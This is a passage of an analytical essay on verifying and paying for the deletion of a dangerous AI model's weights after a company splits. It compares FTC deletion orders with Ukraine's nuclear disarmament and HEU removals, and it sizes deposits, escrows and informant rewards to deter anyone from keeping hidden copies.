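Even after perfect deletion, the cost of training a replacement from scratch falls over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing. Barnett collects estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability drops by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the low end of that wide range matters for an agreement meant to last.

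Wilf-Townsend cites an estimate of around $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. If the price of computing stays the same and the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching that model would cost about $26 million after one year and under $9 million after two. At a factor of 60, it would cost $1.3 million after one year and about $22,000 after two. The cost would fall to a hundredth of the original in a little over four years at the slower rate and about thirteen months at the faster one. These sums leave out staff, data and failed attempts, and a factor of 60 may well not last. Still, it seems reasonable to conclude that deleting a model gives a few years at best before many more parties can afford to make an equivalent.

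Uranium inspectors have a steadier measure, because the separative work (SWU) needed to enrich a given amount of uranium to a given level stays the same even as centrifuges improve. The parties can keep a destroyed AI model hard to rebuild from scratch only by slowing AI research itself. Barnett thinks governments would likely need some restrictions on AI research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months, and he rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Two halves of a company can't slow that progress on their own, but they can make sure that neither gets a head start over the rest of the world from what the old company left behind.

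### Deletion orders in the United States

Since 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has ordered several companies to destroy models trained on data they had obtained or used unlawfully. According to Wilf-Townsend, the first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested personal information from Facebook users to target advertisements. A later order allowed the camera maker Ring to keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible". Orders in January 2025 covered the data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics.

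The Everalbum case is the most informative example of how such an order works. Everalbum ran a photo storage app, Ever, and trained face-recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about this and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information, and to confirm this in a written statement under penalty of perjury. Under the order, the FTC could require further sworn reports and records, and its staff could interview anyone at the company who agreed. The order did not provide for an outsider to examine the company's computers.

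A year after the order, the company, by then called Paravision, filed a report on its compliance. In its only sentence about deletion, it said that it had submitted the statements on time. It also said that its face recognition ranked among the best in the world and that none of the technology it was selling had been trained on data from the Ever app. The company still had its engineers and other pictures from public collections, its own staff and foreign suppliers. If the statements were true, the order took away the models built partly with users' photos but left the company well able to build others. That may have been enough for a privacy regulator, but by the measure of recovery cost, the order did not destroy the company's ability to build face recognition.

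WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo faced a similar order in 2022 over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. The Justice Department announced that the companies would pay a $1.5 million penalty and destroy algorithms derived from the data. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), explains that the companies had to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, as Everalbum did.

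Rite Aid's case is the closest to that of A and B because the pharmacy chain was bankrupt at the time. The FTC accused it of using face recognition that wrongly identified customers as criminals. The order, which the FTC (2023) filed in a federal court in Pennsylvania, also needed the Bankruptcy Court's approval. It required Rite Aid to delete its customers' images and any models derived from them. According to HIPAA Journal, a trade publication on medical privacy, the company had 45 days to delete the photos and videos, and 60 days to identify every third party that had received them and tell it to do the same. An FTC announcement adds that the chief executive had to certify compliance every year. If the company closed down, it would have no chief executive to sign the certificate.

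By 2026 the FTC seemed to be losing interest in deletion as a remedy. In March it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. A former FTC official quoted in The New Republic's *Trump's FTC Settles With Match Over Nightmare Dating App Case* objected that the agency had not ordered Clarifai to delete the models it had trained on the photos. On the day of the settlement, an FTC commissioner called the deletion of data and algorithms one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

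Clarifai says it then deleted them anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that the company certified to the FTC on 7 April, twelve years after receiving the photos, that the data was gone. Nine days later, Clarifai told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who had criticised the settlement, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them.

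| Case | What had to go | Who confirmed it | Form of the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Models trained on users' biometric information | The company | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Models trained on children's data | The companies | Statement sworn under penalty of perjury |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Customers' images and models derived from them | The chief executive | Yearly certificate of compliance with the whole order |
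| Clarifai, 2026 | Nothing, under the settlement with OkCupid | Clarifai | Certificate to the FTC for the data, and an assurance to a congresswoman's office for the models |

No outsider appears to have run a technical check on any of these confirmations. A sworn statement carries some weight because the signer risks prosecution and a colleague could report a lie. That is probably enough for a company that expects to stay in business and has little to gain from an old model. It would be more tempting to keep a hidden copy worth $100 million. After a split, even an honest signer may unknowingly swear to something false.

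The Everalbum order binds the company's "successors and assigns". The company must also give a copy of the order to any business that results from a change in its structure and tell the FTC within 14 days of a sale, dissolution or bankruptcy filing. A and B could copy these terms almost word for word into their separation agreement. But the order also lets the company keep anything that another law or court order requires it to preserve, including evidence in pending lawsuits, as long as it describes what it is keeping and later swears that it has deleted it. A failed AI company is likely to be in several lawsuits at once, so this exception could delay a dangerous model's destruction for years.

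Private plaintiffs have also asked for deletion. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI for training models on its articles, wants the court to order the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate them. The best-known settlement so far is in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the book files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, along with copies made from those files, subject to its legal duties to preserve evidence. Anthropic was to destroy the files itself, and the settlement did not require it to delete any models, so it could keep selling any it had trained on them.

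### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend supports model deletion but thinks the FTC's version could be wildly excessive. He calls it a "no bad bytes" rule because a company must delete a model if any of its training data was unlawful, however little that data contributed. A company could have to delete a model trained on billions of lawful photos because of a handful of improperly collected ones. The threat of deletion would also give plaintiffs with small claims enormous bargaining power over companies whose models are their most valuable assets. FTC officials have defended the remedy as a kind of disgorgement, which makes wrongdoers give up their gains. Wilf-Townsend answers that disgorgement must be proportionate to the unjust gain and causally linked to it.

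He proposes that courts consider three things before they order deletion. The first is how culpable the defendant was, including whether it knew that the data was unlawful. The second is how the hardship that deletion would cause the defendant compares with the harm that keeping the model would do to the plaintiff, taking third parties into account. The third is whether a narrower remedy would be enough. Courts traditionally weigh these factors in equity, the branch of law that gives judges discretion over remedies, so he thinks they could apply them to model deletion without new legislation. When he wrote, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute dealt with it specifically.

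If a court applied this test to the dangerous model that A and B inherited, it might have no culpability to weigh, because the developer may have done nothing wrong. The loss to the companies and their creditors might be $100 million, but the harm to outsiders could be far greater, so a judge who believed the evidence of danger would find that hardship favoured deletion. The dispute would then be about the alternatives to deletion. A creditor would propose locking the weights away, and whoever wanted them deleted would have to explain why that was not enough.

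A judge might never have the chance to order deletion. Wilf-Townsend notes that deletion is a remedy and cannot itself be grounds for a lawsuit, and it is hard to name a law that a company breaks merely by owning a dangerous model. The FTC's orders all responded to a broken promise or an unlawful use of data. Unless a legislature creates a duty to delete, A and B will have to put one in a contract, and each will want something in return.

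## Payment for giving the asset up

A holder that gives up a dangerous asset usually wants payment for it. The money compensates for the asset's value and covers the cost of removing it, which a poor successor may be unable to afford. It also gives that successor a reason to cooperate when it has more urgent problems. But a seller who secretly keeps part of the asset collects the same money as one who hands over everything, so the parties also have to penalize cheating. Diplomats managed this fairly well for nuclear weapons by paying in small steps. Small steps don't work for AI models, so the seller would have to put its own money at risk instead.

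### What Ukraine wanted money for

Ukraine inherited its share of the Soviet arsenal while its economy was shrinking fast. *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer's history of the negotiations, describes two Ukrainian demands about money. Ukraine wanted the value of the highly enriched uranium in the warheads, which Russia could dilute into fuel for nuclear power stations. It also wanted money to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers. Russia insisted that the warheads were its own but treated the missiles and bombers as Ukrainian, which spared it the cost of scrapping them.

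In 1993, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators worked out on their own most of the formula for compensating Ukraine for the uranium. Russia would dismantle the warheads and send Ukraine fuel rods containing an equivalent amount of low-enriched uranium (LEU), the grade used in power stations, minus the cost of conversion. In September the two presidents announced a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, but it collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had given up too much for too little, while Russian officials accused Ukraine of no longer agreeing to transfer "all" the weapons. American diplomats then took a larger part in the talks.

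In 1991 Congress authorised an initial $400 million to help reduce the former Soviet arsenal, through a programme usually known as Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who launched it. At first the United States would not give Ukraine any of this money until the Rada had ratified the Lisbon Protocol and agreed to join the NPT. In June 1993 it offered to start the aid as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. This was a better trigger for payment because outsiders can check whether a warhead has been physically removed, whereas the Rada's vote that November came with conditions that nearly cancelled it.

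### The terms of the Trilateral Statement

Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994) in Moscow, along with an annex on the first steps. The table gives the material terms. Ukraine was also to receive security assurances.

| Who | What | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Send Russia at least 200 warheads from SS-19 and SS-24 missiles | Within ten months |
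| Ukraine | Take the warheads off all its SS-24s | Within ten months |
| Ukraine | Send Russia all the other warheads | "In the shortest possible time" |
| Russia | Send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tons of LEU | Within ten months |
| Russia | Send fuel as compensation for the other warheads | Over the same period as the warheads |
| United States | Advance Russia $60 million | At the start |
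| United States | Give Ukraine at least $175 million in Nunn-Lugar aid | No date |

The opening exchange came to half a ton of LEU per warhead, which a rough calculation suggests was in the right range. Blending a kilogram of 90% HEU with natural uranium to the 4.4% typical of reactor fuel gives about 24 kilograms of LEU, so half a ton of LEU corresponds to about 21 kilograms of HEU. The calculation can't show whether Ukraine got full value, because outsiders do not know exactly how much HEU each warhead held and Russia was entitled to subtract its costs.

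Russia's atomic energy ministry was short of cash and had to pay for making the fuel almost immediately. The United States solved this with the $60 million advance, which it would deduct from its payments under a separate contract. Under that contract, Russia was turning 500 tons of HEU from dismantled warheads into LEU and selling it to the United States. The advance was probably the cheapest part of the deal, because Washington expected to owe Russia the money anyway.

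The Nunn-Lugar money paid for removal, mainly the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers. The $175 million was a minimum. By the end of April 1996, the US had committed almost $400 million in aid to Ukraine, according to a White House fact sheet from that June, which accompanies the US Department of State's *The US-Russia-Ukraine Trilateral Statement and Annex* (1994).

The presidents made two promises in private letters. Kravchuk promised to transfer every warhead by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend in the Rada because START I would have allowed seven years. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads that had left Ukraine by May 1992. He wanted this kept private because other former Soviet republics had also sent tactical weapons to Russia and might ask for the same.

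### How the exchange went

In early February 1994, Russian and Ukrainian officials agreed on monthly schedules for the warheads and the fuel. They also agreed that Russia would pay for some 2,500 tactical warheads by writing off $400 million to $520 million of Ukraine's debts, or between $160,000 and about $210,000 per warhead. Ukraine owed Russia $1.5 billion to $2 billion for natural gas. Strobe Talbott, the American diplomat who had suggested the write-off, had pointed out that Russia had little prospect of collecting that money. The write-off therefore cost Russia much less than its face value.

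Ukraine sent the first 60 strategic warheads in March. Its officials complained that the fuel was slow to arrive, but in April they reported that deliveries had begun. By November Russia had taken 400 warheads, twice the minimum, according to a 1999 publication quoted by Kyiv Post (2023). In May 1996 a disagreement over the debt write-off for the tactical warheads threatened to stop the last shipments. The two governments resolved it, and the last two trains left on 31 May, a day before the deadline.

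Ukraine had been in a much weaker position over the tactical warheads because it gave them up before anyone had agreed to pay for them. It then spent almost two years getting Russia to agree to an amount, and probably succeeded only because it still had the strategic warheads, which Russia wanted just as much.

Ukraine also had a reason not to hold out for a better price. Its warheads had short shelf lives, so they were worth less to it every year (Pifer, Brookings, 2014). An AI model likewise loses value once competitors start to catch up, so the creditors of a failed developer should also prefer an early deal.

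### Uranium from Kazakhstan and Serbia

Removing the uranium from two other sites was simpler, since each shipment took place in a single operation. Officials in newly independent Kazakhstan found about 600 kilograms of HEU at the Ulba plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk. According to Air Force Magazine (1995), Soviet scientists had intended it for research on naval reactors and abandoned the project when the Soviet Union dissolved. The Kazakh government quickly realised that it could not look after the material and, Porth (1994) reports in *Kazakh Nuclear Material Gets Safe Storage in U.S*, asked the United States for help. In a secret operation called Project Sapphire, an American team packed the uranium and flew it to the United States for storage in Tennessee. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American foundation, gives the amount as 581 kilograms and the date as 21 November 1994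 in *Ulba Metallurgical Plant*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates that this was enough for about 20 bombs.

Nobody outside the two governments seems to know what the United States paid. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported "several hundred million dollars", while RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* estimates tens of millions and adds that no one has ever confirmed the amount. American officials refused to publish the price because, like Yeltsin, they feared that every other holder would then ask for at least as much, making it a "floor" for later negotiations. A government that bought a dangerous AI model would have another reason to keep the price secret, because a high price might encourage other companies to build dangerous models to sell.

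The second site was the Vinca Institute, a research centre near Belgrade in what was left of Yugoslavia. It held 48 kilograms of 80% HEU as fresh reactor fuel, in 5,046 small pieces. Bleek (2003) calculates in *Project Vinca* that this was barely enough for one bomb of the simplest design. Because the fuel was only slightly radioactive, a thief could have carried it off without much danger. On 22 August 2002, a Russian aircraft flew it to Russia for down-blending.

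Yugoslavia would not release the highly enriched uranium unless somebody helped pay to manage 2.4 tons of highly radioactive spent fuel at Vinca. The US government had no legal authority to do so, so NTI offered up to $5 million, which it paid through the IAEA (NTI 2002). *International Operation Removes Uranium From Serbia* (Kerr 2002) puts the State Department's contribution at about $2 million. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported nearly $3 million, of which $2 million went on packing, transport and security. The two figures may count different things.

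| Case | What left | Payment | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 1994–96 | About 1,900 strategic warheads | Reactor fuel, and almost $400 million in aid committed by April 1996 | Russia for the fuel, the United States for the aid |
| Ukraine, by 1992 | About 2,500 tactical warheads | $400–520 million off its debts, agreed in 1994 | Russia |
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | About 600 kg of HEU | Tens or hundreds of millions of dollars | United States |
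| Yugoslavia, 2002 | 48 kg of HEU | $2–3 million for the move, up to $5 million for spent fuel | State Department for the move, NTI for the spent fuel |

Removing the spent fuel cost much more than $5 million. The IAEA later signed a $4.3 million contract just to start preparing it for transport, and was negotiating another for nearly $5.5 million. By April 2008 the European Commission had agreed to provide $8.63 million and the project still needed $25 million, according to Scoop's *UN-backed effort to remove dangerous nuclear fuel from Serbia moves ahead* (2008). The $5 million was enough to remove the fresh fuel, but 13 kilograms of irradiated HEU stayed at Vinca until donors provided the rest of the money.

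Bleek concludes that the US government needs an office that is free to negotiate compensation packages case by case. This seems right for AI companies too. The people who control a failed developer's weights may care most about unpaid wages or a data-centre lease they can't get out of, and a payer who could settle those debts might spend less than one who offered money for the model. The payer should not offer free computing time, because the company could use it to train a replacement. The fuel rods given to Ukraine carried no such risk, because the country had no enrichment plant.

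### Why instalments work for warheads

Russia and Ukraine had little reason to trust each other in 1994, and the monthly schedule limited how much they had to. Suppose a seller hands over an asset in n equal deliveries. If the buyer is supposed to pay for each delivery when it arrives but refuses, the seller loses at most 1/n of the asset and keeps the rest. If the buyer pays for each delivery in advance and the seller fails to send one, the buyer loses at most 1/n of the total price.

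Ukraine transferred its 1,900 strategic warheads over 27 months. Equal monthly shipments would have carried about 70 each, so either side would have risked less than 4% of the total at any time. In a single exchange, one government would have had to trust the other with the full amount.

The seller has nothing left to withhold after the last delivery, which is why Ukraine's dispute over the debt write-off became urgent in May 1996. The remedy is to settle old claims before that delivery, as the two governments did.

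Paying in instalments also protected the parties' money better than their security. The uranium in 100 warheads is worth about a hundred times as much as the uranium in one, so a fair price for each shipment is easy to calculate. But a state that had sent away 1,800 warheads and kept 100 would still have been a formidable nuclear power. Most of the military benefit to the buyer comes when the seller gives up its last few weapons, and with AI models all of the benefit comes when the last copy is deleted.

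### Why instalments fail for weights

Let V be the value of the whole asset to whoever holds it. A seller who keeps k of n warheads keeps uranium worth about kV/n, but a seller who keeps even one copy of a model's weights keeps the full value V.

Suppose a payer offers companies A and B $10 million for each of the ten copies of their model that they delete. After nine deletions, the companies would have $90 million and a model that works as well as it did before. Paying by the copy would also encourage them to make more copies, since each takes only a few minutes to make and would earn another $10 million.

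The payer could instead withhold the whole sum until the tenth deletion. That would protect the payer from a company that stopped at nine, but not from one that had an eleventh copy. The company still has the model until it deletes the last copy, and an outsider can't tell which copy is the last.

### The size of a deposit

The parties can instead ask the seller to leave a deposit, D, with a neutral third party for an agreed number of years. If someone proves during that time that the seller kept a copy, the seller forfeits the deposit. Otherwise, the third party returns it.

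Let p be the probability that someone discovers a kept copy while the deposit is still at stake. An honest seller gets the deposit back and gains nothing. A dishonest seller gains V from the copy but loses D with probability p, so its expected gain is V − pD. Cheating doesn't pay if pD is at least V, which means that

D ≥ V / p

In the example, a hidden copy is worth $100 million. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the deposit has to be at least $400 million. The required deposit rises quickly as discovery becomes less likely.

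| Chance of discovery | Smallest sufficient deposit |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200 million |
| 1 in 4 | $400 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |

The formula assumes that the seller cares only about average gains and has already got the full value out of the copy by the time someone finds it. A smaller deposit would keep a cautious seller honest, while a desperate one might need a larger deposit.

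If the payer can take back its payment when it finds a copy, the payment counts toward the deposit. A refundable payment of $100 million would leave A and B to deposit $300 million themselves. A payment that they keep even if the payer finds a copy has no effect on whether they cheat.

The parties also have to decide how long to hold the deposit. If the chance of discovery is 10% in each year, it reaches about 27% over three years, and a deposit of about $370 million is enough. If the parties returned the money after one year, they would need $1 billion. Releasing the deposit early is risky even though the model is losing value, because a cheating company could have earned most of its $100 million by then.

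An honest seller can also lose its deposit if a copy stolen before the split surfaces and nobody can prove where it came from. Let q be the chance of this. An honest seller then expects to lose qD, so honesty is the better choice only if (p − q)D is at least V. With p at 25% and q at 5%, the required deposit rises to $500 million, and an honest company expects to lose $25 million of it. The payer would probably have to add that amount to the price.

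If A's forfeited deposit went to B, B would profit by planting a copy on one of A's old servers. A government that received the money might be too quick to believe an accusation. It would be safer to give the money to someone with no part in the case and let an independent arbitrator decide whether the seller had cheated.

### Why a dissolving company can't pay it

A company that is closing down usually doesn't have $400 million to spare. If it is bankrupt, its cash belongs to the estate, and creditors would object to locking that cash away for years when it could be lost through no fault of theirs. A lender would be unlikely to help, because if the deposit were lost, the company would no longer exist to repay the loan.

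Even if the company found the money for a deposit, the threat of losing it would fall on the wrong people. Once the company had dissolved, any money returned would go to its creditors, so an engineer with a copy at home would lose nothing if the deposit were forfeited. The formula has to hold for each person who could keep a copy, based on what that person would gain and lose.

Several things could take the deposit's place, though each covers only part of it.

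Buyers of companies often place part of the price with a third party for a year or two in case hidden problems appear. A bankruptcy court could approve a similar arrangement when the trustee sells a failed AI developer's offices, contracts and code, with part of the proceeds reaching the creditors only if no copy of the deleted model surfaced. The company would need no cash of its own, and the creditors would want the trustee to search thoroughly before the sale. But the amount held back can't exceed the sale price. If the other assets sold for $150 million, holding back all of it would deter cheating worth $100 million only if the chance of discovery were at least two in three. Creditors who found a copy during the waiting period would also be tempted to say nothing, so the agreement should let them keep most of the money if they report it themselves.

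**Insurance.** An insurer could promise to pay the $400 million if a copy surfaced, for a much smaller premium. If it put the chance of paying out at 5%, the premium would have to be more than $20 million. The insurer would want to inspect the company first, which would be useful in itself. But ordinary insurance shifts the loss away from the person who cheats, and insurers rarely cover deliberate wrongdoing. A surety bond fits better, because the issuer pays the claim and then pursues the company for the money. A dissolved company couldn't repay it, so the issuer would probably ask for guarantees from the successors or the directors.

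**Personal liability.** Directors and engineers could accept personal penalties. They may be less tempted than the company to keep a copy. To deter an engineer who expected $5 million from a secret buyer and a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $20 million. Few engineers have that much, but a prison sentence can deter people whom a fine cannot. The successors could also withhold part of each person's severance pay or shares for several years and cancel it if that person was found to have kept a copy. This would bind only people who had signed an agreement, so it would not cover a thief.

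**Rewards for informants.** A reward makes discovery more likely, so the deposit can be smaller. If it raised the chance of discovery from one in four to one in two, the deposit needed would fall from $400 million to $200 million. The reward could come out of the forfeited money, so the payer would owe nothing unless a copy existed.

A reward for reporting a hidden copy works best against a group. If five people share a copy worth $100 million, each can expect about $20 million, so a reward of $25 million gives each of them a reason to report the others. Each new member shrinks the shares and adds another possible informant, which makes it hard to hide a copy that many people have to help run. A lone engineer who has told nobody has no accomplices to fear, although a buyer might still report the copy.

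The reward must not go to anyone who made or hid the copy, or people would keep copies to claim the reward later. But those people know the most, so the agreement could offer them protection from prosecution, though no money, if they come forward.

Companies A and B could combine these measures. If rewards raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the companies would need $200 million at stake, with $150 million from the sale of other assets and $50 million from a surety, for example. Nobody has good evidence on how far a reward would raise the chance of discovery, and if the chance stayed at one in four, they would need $400 million.

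## Security assurances and other promises

In return for its warheads, Ukraine wanted fuel, money and promises about how Russia and the Western powers would treat it afterwards. It was sending the warheads to Russia, the neighbour it had most reason to fear. It got security assurances, which are weaker than guarantees. A state that gives a security guarantee must defend the other, as NATO's members must defend one another. An assurance is a political promise to respect or support a state, and nobody has to fight if someone breaks it.

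Translation can blur the distinction between assurances and guarantees. The French version in the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances* (1994) calls the promises "garanties de sécurité", although only the English, Russian and Ukrainian texts are authentic. The distinction was not perfectly clear even in English. Sherman Garnett, a former Pentagon official, wrote in a 1995 article that the promises were not the same as America's guarantees to its allies, "Yet they cannot be empty promises either." Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association republished the article in 2014.

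### The Budapest Memorandum

On 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT, the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom signed the Budapest Memorandum with it. The three powers committed themselves to do six things:

1. Respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. Refrain from threatening or using force against its territory or political independence, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows.
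3. Refrain from using economic pressure to make Ukraine serve their interests.
4. Seek immediate action by the UN Security Council to help Ukraine if it faces aggression, or a threat of it, in which nuclear weapons are used.
5. Never use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state.
6. Consult one another if a situation raises a question about these commitments.

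Only the fourth commitment in the Budapest Memorandum offers Ukraine help, and it covers only nuclear aggression. It also depends on the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The consultation clause requires the parties to talk but sets no deadline and no consequence for a breach. Kimball describes the memorandum as a political document with no enforcement mechanism.

Most of the commitments repeated what the three powers had promised in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 or in connection with the NPT. But Russia's commitment on borders went further than its earlier ones. Its previous agreements had recognised Ukraine's territory only "within the framework of" the Soviet Union or the CIS, and in April 1992 its foreign minister had told the Russian parliament that this recognition depended on Ukraine's staying in the CIS. The memorandum dropped that condition. Garnett called its wording the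 strongest on Ukraine's borders that Russia had ever accepted.

Members of the Rada had wanted stronger assurances. Leonid Kuchma, who had succeeded Kravchuk as president that summer, instead sought to have Ukraine sign the document rather than just receive it. The Rada voted 301 to 8 to join the NPT.

Russia and the United States confirmed the assurances in a joint statement in 2009. In March 2014, after Ukraine's president fled during months of unrest, Russian troops entered Crimea and Russia annexed it. The Arms Control Association quotes the Russian foreign ministry as saying that Russia had given its assurances to "the legitimate government of Ukraine", not to the people who had taken power in what it called a coup. Anyone who receives a promise after a break-up should worry about this excuse, because governments and managements change and the other side can always claim it made the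 promise to someone else.

Russian officials also refused to attend a meeting with American and Ukrainian officials about the memorandum, so the consultation clause failed the first time Ukraine badly needed it. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations that October. Registration lets a state invoke an agreement before UN bodies but does not oblige anyone to enforce it. Russia began a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. According to UNN's *Why the Budapest Memorandum became a bitter lesson in Ukraine's history*, Russia marked the memorandum's anniversary in December 2026 by firing ballistic missiles at Kyiv.

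### Weapons for promises

Many people conclude from this that no one should trade a weapon for a promise. They argue that the party that disarms bears the risk, because it cannot undo its disarmament if the other party breaks the promise. Each step of this argument is partly right.

Ukraine's disarmament was close to irreversible, but its warheads would have expired within five to ten years anyway. To have a deterrent in 2014, Ukraine would have needed an industry to make new ones. By 1996 it had given up a few years' possession of weapons it could not launch and a head start on an industry that its leaders had not decided to build.

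Russia broke its promises in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. But Ukraine did receive the fuel that Russia had promised in return for the warheads, and the money that the United States had promised for scrapping the missiles. Ukraine could enforce the promise of fuel by stopping the next train of warheads if the fuel didn't arrive. By the time Russian troops entered Crimea, it had no warheads left to withhold, so it had no means of its own to enforce the memorandum's promises when they mattered most.

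After June 1996 Ukraine bore most of the risk, but the bargain was a mistake only if keeping the weapons would have been safer. Two American scholars debated that question in the summer of 1993, after Ukraine had signed the Lisbon Protocol but before the Trilateral Statement settled the terms.

### The debate of 1993

In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, Mearsheimer (1993) argued that Ukraine could not match Russia's conventional forces, since Russia was about three times as powerful by population, economic output and industry. He also thought no state, including the United States, would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee. He concluded that only nuclear weapons could deter a Russian attack. He wanted Washington to drop its objections and help Ukraine become a nuclear power quietly.

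Mearsheimer answered four objections. One was that other states would follow Ukraine's example. He replied that frightened states need no example, and that a Russian reconquest of Ukraine would be more likely to push Germany and Poland toward the bomb. Some experts doubted that Ukraine could protect its arsenal or manage it responsibly. Mearsheimer pointed out that Ukrainians had held many posts in the Soviet security apparatus, and he worked through a surprise attack in which Russia destroyed every bomber and 90% of Ukraine's 176 missiles. In that case, Ukraine would still have 13 SS-19s and 5 SS-24s, carrying 128 warheads, and it could devastate Russia if 13 of those warheads reached Russian cities.

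Others feared that Russia would attack before the arsenal was ready. He accepted that Moscow would consider an attack but thought the chance of even a few warheads landing on Russian cities would deter it. The last objection was that deterrence might fail. He admitted that relying on it was a "Faustian bargain" but preferred it to a reasonable chance of a large conventional war.

A serious weakness of the calculation about surviving missiles is that it assumes Ukraine could launch them. Mearsheimer noted that Ukraine supposedly had neither the authority nor the capability to do so, but he expected the command system that Kyiv was developing to solve this. However, the five SS-24s, with 50 of the 128 warheads, could not have hit anything in European Russia, and the SS-19s that carried the other 78 were due to retire in 1998. Ukraine would have had to make both types of missile usable and then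 replace the SS-19s within about five years, with Russia watching.

Steven Miller replied in the same issue of Foreign Affairs with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He challenged the argument's two central claims, that Ukrainian weapons would keep the peace in the region and make Ukraine secure, but granted that neither was easy to dismiss.

Evidence from inside Ukraine favours Miller's side. Garnett reports polls in which only a third of Ukrainians wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent. He judged that a nuclear policy would have divided the country, because about 11 million of its 51 million people were ethnic Russians and many other citizens also found it hard to think of Russia as an enemy. Senior officers lobbied against the weapons because they needed the money to house and train their troops. Some of the deputies who signed the April 1993 statement claiming ownership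 later said they had done so to get a better price from Moscow. Washington may have misread Ukraine's motives. Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Western theories of deterrence led American leaders to assume that Ukraine wanted the weapons as a deterrent.

| Mearsheimer's prediction in 1993 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No state would give Ukraine a meaningful guarantee | It received only assurances |
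| Relations with Russia would worsen, with Crimea among the likely disputes | Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 |
| Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever other states did | The last warheads left in 1996 |
| A Russian attack would eventually defeat Ukraine's conventional forces | Ukraine was still fighting almost five years after the 2022 invasion, with Western help |

He was right about the danger, but the people who have studied the negotiations most closely doubt that the remedy would have worked. In *The Trilateral Process*, Pifer counts the deal as a success because it met the minimum demands of all three governments. The deal also opened the way to better relations with the West. By the end of the 1990s Ukraine was among the largest recipients of American aid, and in 1997 it agreed to a "distinctive partnership" with NATO.

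The invasion has not changed his mind. He told Averre, in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can't Make Same Mistake with Putin*, that most of the infrastructure for maintaining the warheads was in Russia and would have cost a huge amount to replace. He also doubted that NATO, the European Union or most countries would have engaged warmly with Ukraine if it had tried to keep the warheads.

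Budjeryn (2016), in *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, condemns Russia's breach but calls the popular version of the story a "facile narrative" that leaves out important facts. One is that Ukraine possessed the warheads but never had full control of them. The Foreign Service Journal (2022) summarises her later view that the memorandum failed because Russia did not respect it and the United States was not paying enough attention. It adds that most outside experts do not firmly support the idea that Ukraine should have kept its weapons.

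Ukraine was probably right to give up the weapons, but it received too little protection in return. The three powers could have listed in advance the sanctions and arms deliveries that would follow an attack, though it is doubtful that Washington would have agreed to that in 1994. The same difficulty has come up in talks about ending the present war. According to Khaleej Times' *Ukraine cannot risk another Budapest Memorandum as Trump delays guarantees* (2026), American envoys offered Ukraine "Article Five-like" guarantees in December 2025, named after the NATO treaty's promise of mutual defence. Eleven months later President Trump declined to discuss guarantees until there was a peace deal. Ukraine would then have to make concessions before knowing what it would get in return.

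The broken promise also harms later negotiations. The same commentary reports that hardliners in Iran, which American and Israeli forces had been striking since February 2026, were pushing a bill to leave the NPT. A Ukrainian settlement without guarantees would strengthen their case. The memory of Budapest may also make an AI company's directors wary when governments want them to delete a model.

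### What two successors would promise each other

Companies A and B are in a different position from Ukraine because they hold the same model and each wants the other to delete its copy too. Suppose that both would be better off if neither had the model, because it is dangerous and a race between them would be expensive. The table gives invented results for A, in millions of dollars.

| | B deletes every copy | B keeps a hidden copy |
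|---|---|---|
| A deletes every copy | 0 | −50 |
| A keeps a hidden copy | +100 | −20 |

Whatever B does, A does better by keeping a copy, and B can reason in the same way. Each would then end up with −20 when they could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The companies should wipe their declared copies at the same time, in front of witnesses from both sides, because if A went first, B could watch and then openly refuse. But this does nothing about undeclared copies, which are the ones the table covers, so each company also needs to put money at risk. If cheating cost a company $100 million on average, A's results from keeping a copy would fall to 0 and −120, and it would have no reason to cheat. The temptation is greatest when the other company is honest, so the deposit has to be large even between companies that trust each other fairly well.

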